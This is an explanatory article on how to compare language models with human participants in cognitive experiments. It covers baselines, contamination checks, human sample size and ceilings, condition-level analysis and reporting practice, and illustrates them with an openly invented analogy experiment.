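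By 2020, language models were getting more than 90% right. Researchers then deleted the first half of each sentence, leaving only fragments such as "because it's too small". Nobody could work out the answer from these fragments, yet models chose the right noun more often than chance. Some of their success must therefore have come from associations between words, such as "small" and "suitcase".

CogGym's baseline answers at random and gets an $R^2$ of 0.07 on text, 0.05 on images and 0.03 on video. All the best models score far above this, which shows only that they use the material in some way. A program that saw only the answer options, or only the last sentence, would be a harder baseline to beat.

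Contamination is a separate problem, because a model that has memorised human results can match them without solving the tasks. Wu and colleagues gave models the anonymised materials of 175 experiments and asked for the titles of the original papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 titles exactly and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5. Gemini's fit to the human data was not significantly better on experiments whose titles it came closer to naming (correlation 0.11).

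This is only mildly reassuring, because a model can learn a finding from a textbook, a later article or a data file without seeing the original paper's title. Recalling a title also doesn't mean recalling the results, so the check is only loosely related to the problem. And with at most 175 experiments, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of 0.2.

Other checks test whether a model has memorized the items. One, called TS-Guessing, hides part of a test question, such as a wrong answer option, and asks the model to fill it in. A model that supplies the exact words has probably seen the question before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends using such checks together with paraphrased questions. It also proposes private sets of at least 100 to 200 questions per subject, written after the models' training ended.

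New questions need to be tested on people first to check that they are as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise a model's lower score might only mean that the new questions are harder. Changing a word or two in a famous question is not enough to make it new. Ivanova points out that a model could still connect a "prize" that doesn't fit in a suitcase with the trophy in the original.

### The human sample

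Many tests of "human-like" AI score models against an answer key and include no human data. Ying and colleagues tested how well such keys match people's answers by giving 117 participants items from nine AI benchmarks. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

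The answer key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A model that agreed with the key would disagree with most people. Participants answered with sliders, while the benchmarks offered fixed choices, so some of the disagreement may come from converting between the two formats, but that can hardly explain a case like this.

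Ying and colleagues recommend measuring human-likeness against people's own answers, keeping the whole distribution instead of only the majority answer, and letting each person give graded judgements. They also asked participants how confident they were in each judgement, which helps separate disagreement between people from individual uncertainty. For example, people disagree about the colours in the photograph known as The Dress, so their pooled answers look like uncertainty even though each person is quite sure.

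The sample also has to be large enough to tell a good simulation from one that matches people by chance, and the 85 people in Cummins's study were too few. When Cummins split them into halves, the correlation between the questionnaires in one half typically differed from that in the other half by 0.24. The typical simulation was off by 0.26. In 99.7% of the splits, at least one of the 252 set-ups came closer than the other half of the people did.

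Reports should also specify who took part. Ivanova notes that educated people in rich Western countries are overrepresented both in psychology experiments and in models' training text. A model that matches this group's responses may not match those of other groups.

CogGym estimates its human ceilings by splitting the original participants into groups. This requires individual answers from enough people, which some experiments lack. The table gives the average $R^2$, here the squared correlation between average human and model responses.

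| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, experiments with enough individual data | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues' abstract gives the figures for all experiments. The second row is the fairer comparison because it covers nearly the same experiments as the ceilings. Using that row makes no real difference for text, but it reduces the best model's score for video by almost half.

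Low scores could also come from mistakes in converting the experiments. To check this, Wu and colleagues had 521 new participants take 15 of the converted experiments. The new human averages agreed with the original ones at an average $R^2$ of 0.84, against 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the conversion had distorted the tasks, the new participants should have matched the original averages poorly too. In three of the 15 experiments, however, the model was closer to the original participants than the new participants were.

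The models could also differ from people because they reason better, as they did on the trick sums. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. People were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, and Gemini's responses matched people's more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

### Looking at separate conditions

An average $R^2$ shows how closely a model's responses match people's, but not where the two differ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their summary scores. Many of the original experiments vary one feature at a time to test a specific part of a theory. A model might, for example, infer what a person wants but not what effort the person is trying to avoid, and a single score for the experiment would not reveal this.

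*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 tasks, condition by condition. In one task, the n-back, participants see a series of items and respond when the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps back. A lure is an item that matches at the wrong distance. Both people and models responded to lures more often than to control items, so the models seem to share a human weakness. But the models also responded far more often than people to ordinary items that matched nothing. A researcher who tested only the difference between lures and controls would have missed this.

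Single items can be just as revealing. In one CogGym experiment, participants learn that a program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and judge whether it is likely to produce 41. Only two of the 11 people who answered (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes on every run, because all the numbers are odd. People apparently also considered whether 41 was close to the other numbers. Wu and colleagues picked this example because the disagreement was extreme, so it doesn't show how common such cases are, but a researcher could test this explanation on new numbers.

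CogGym also cannot yet run experiments in which a trial depends on earlier choices, so it cannot simulate a model working from its own previous choices, as the tests that exposed Centaur's weaknesses did.

### Two reports of one experiment

A report should let another researcher repeat the comparison. Lin asks for the exact model version, date, settings, prompts, raw outputs and code. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that researchers who use a chat website often can't control such settings. The GUIDE-LLM checklist, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), also includes a description of each use of a model. If one model solves the analogies and another sorts the answers, readers need to know about both uses because the two models may have trouble with the same items.

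Suppose a researcher has compared a model with children on analogies and found the proportions used earlier, 70/25/5 for the children and 50/35/15 for the model. A poor report would read:

> The model's response proportions correlated with the children's at r = 0.96, so the model reasons like a child.

A better report of the same invented experiment could read:

> One hundred Dutch children aged nine and ten solved 40 new analogies. A week later they solved 40 altered versions, with a different first pair but the same third word and answer options. The model got the same instructions and practice, in five wordings with 20 runs each. Each run covered all 40 items of a session in one prompt. The researchers wrote the items after the model's training ended. In advance, they registered their measures and the rival explanation that the model picks the word most closely associated with the third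 word.
>
> | | Children | Model |
> |---|---|---|
> | Relational answers | 70% (64–76) | 50% (41–58) |
> | Associative answers | 25% (20–30) | 35% (29–41) |
> | Other answers | 5% (3–7) | 15% (13–18) |
> | Chance that two answers from one respondent are of the same type | 71% | 41% |
> | The same chance if all respondents had identical probabilities | 56% | 40% |
> | Relational answers to altered items | 66% (60–72) | 26% (20–33) |
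> | Altered items that got the original item's relational answer | 9% | 44% |
>
> Brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the children and the lowest and highest of the five wordings for the model. Across the original items, the model's share of relational answers correlated with the children's at 0.55. The correlation with the children was 0.48 for a program that always picked the most closely associated word, and was expected to be 0.91 for a second group of children.
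>
> The model produced the three response types in the same order of frequency as the children, and had trouble with some of the same items. Unlike the children, it often kept its answer when the first pair changed. This suggests it relied much more on association than they did. The result applies to this version of the model and to Dutch children of this age.

The correlation of 0.96 is still correct, but it isn't needed in the second report. The altered items are the most informative part. The children average 68% relational answers across the original and altered items, well above the 50% maximum for a solver that ignores the first pair. The model averages 38%, which such a solver could reach.

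The children's intervals account for each child answering many items. Treating the 4,000 original answers as independent would have given a margin of about 1.4 percentage points for the relational share instead of 6. The model's low consistency within a run shows that it was not imitating a mixture of children with different strategies.

If the model had also given 66% relational answers to the altered items, the researcher could have ruled out simple association with the third word and reported that the model, like the children, uses the first pair. To claim that the model follows the same steps as the children when using the pair, the researcher would still need experiments on the model's internal workings and a well-supported account of how the children solve the items.
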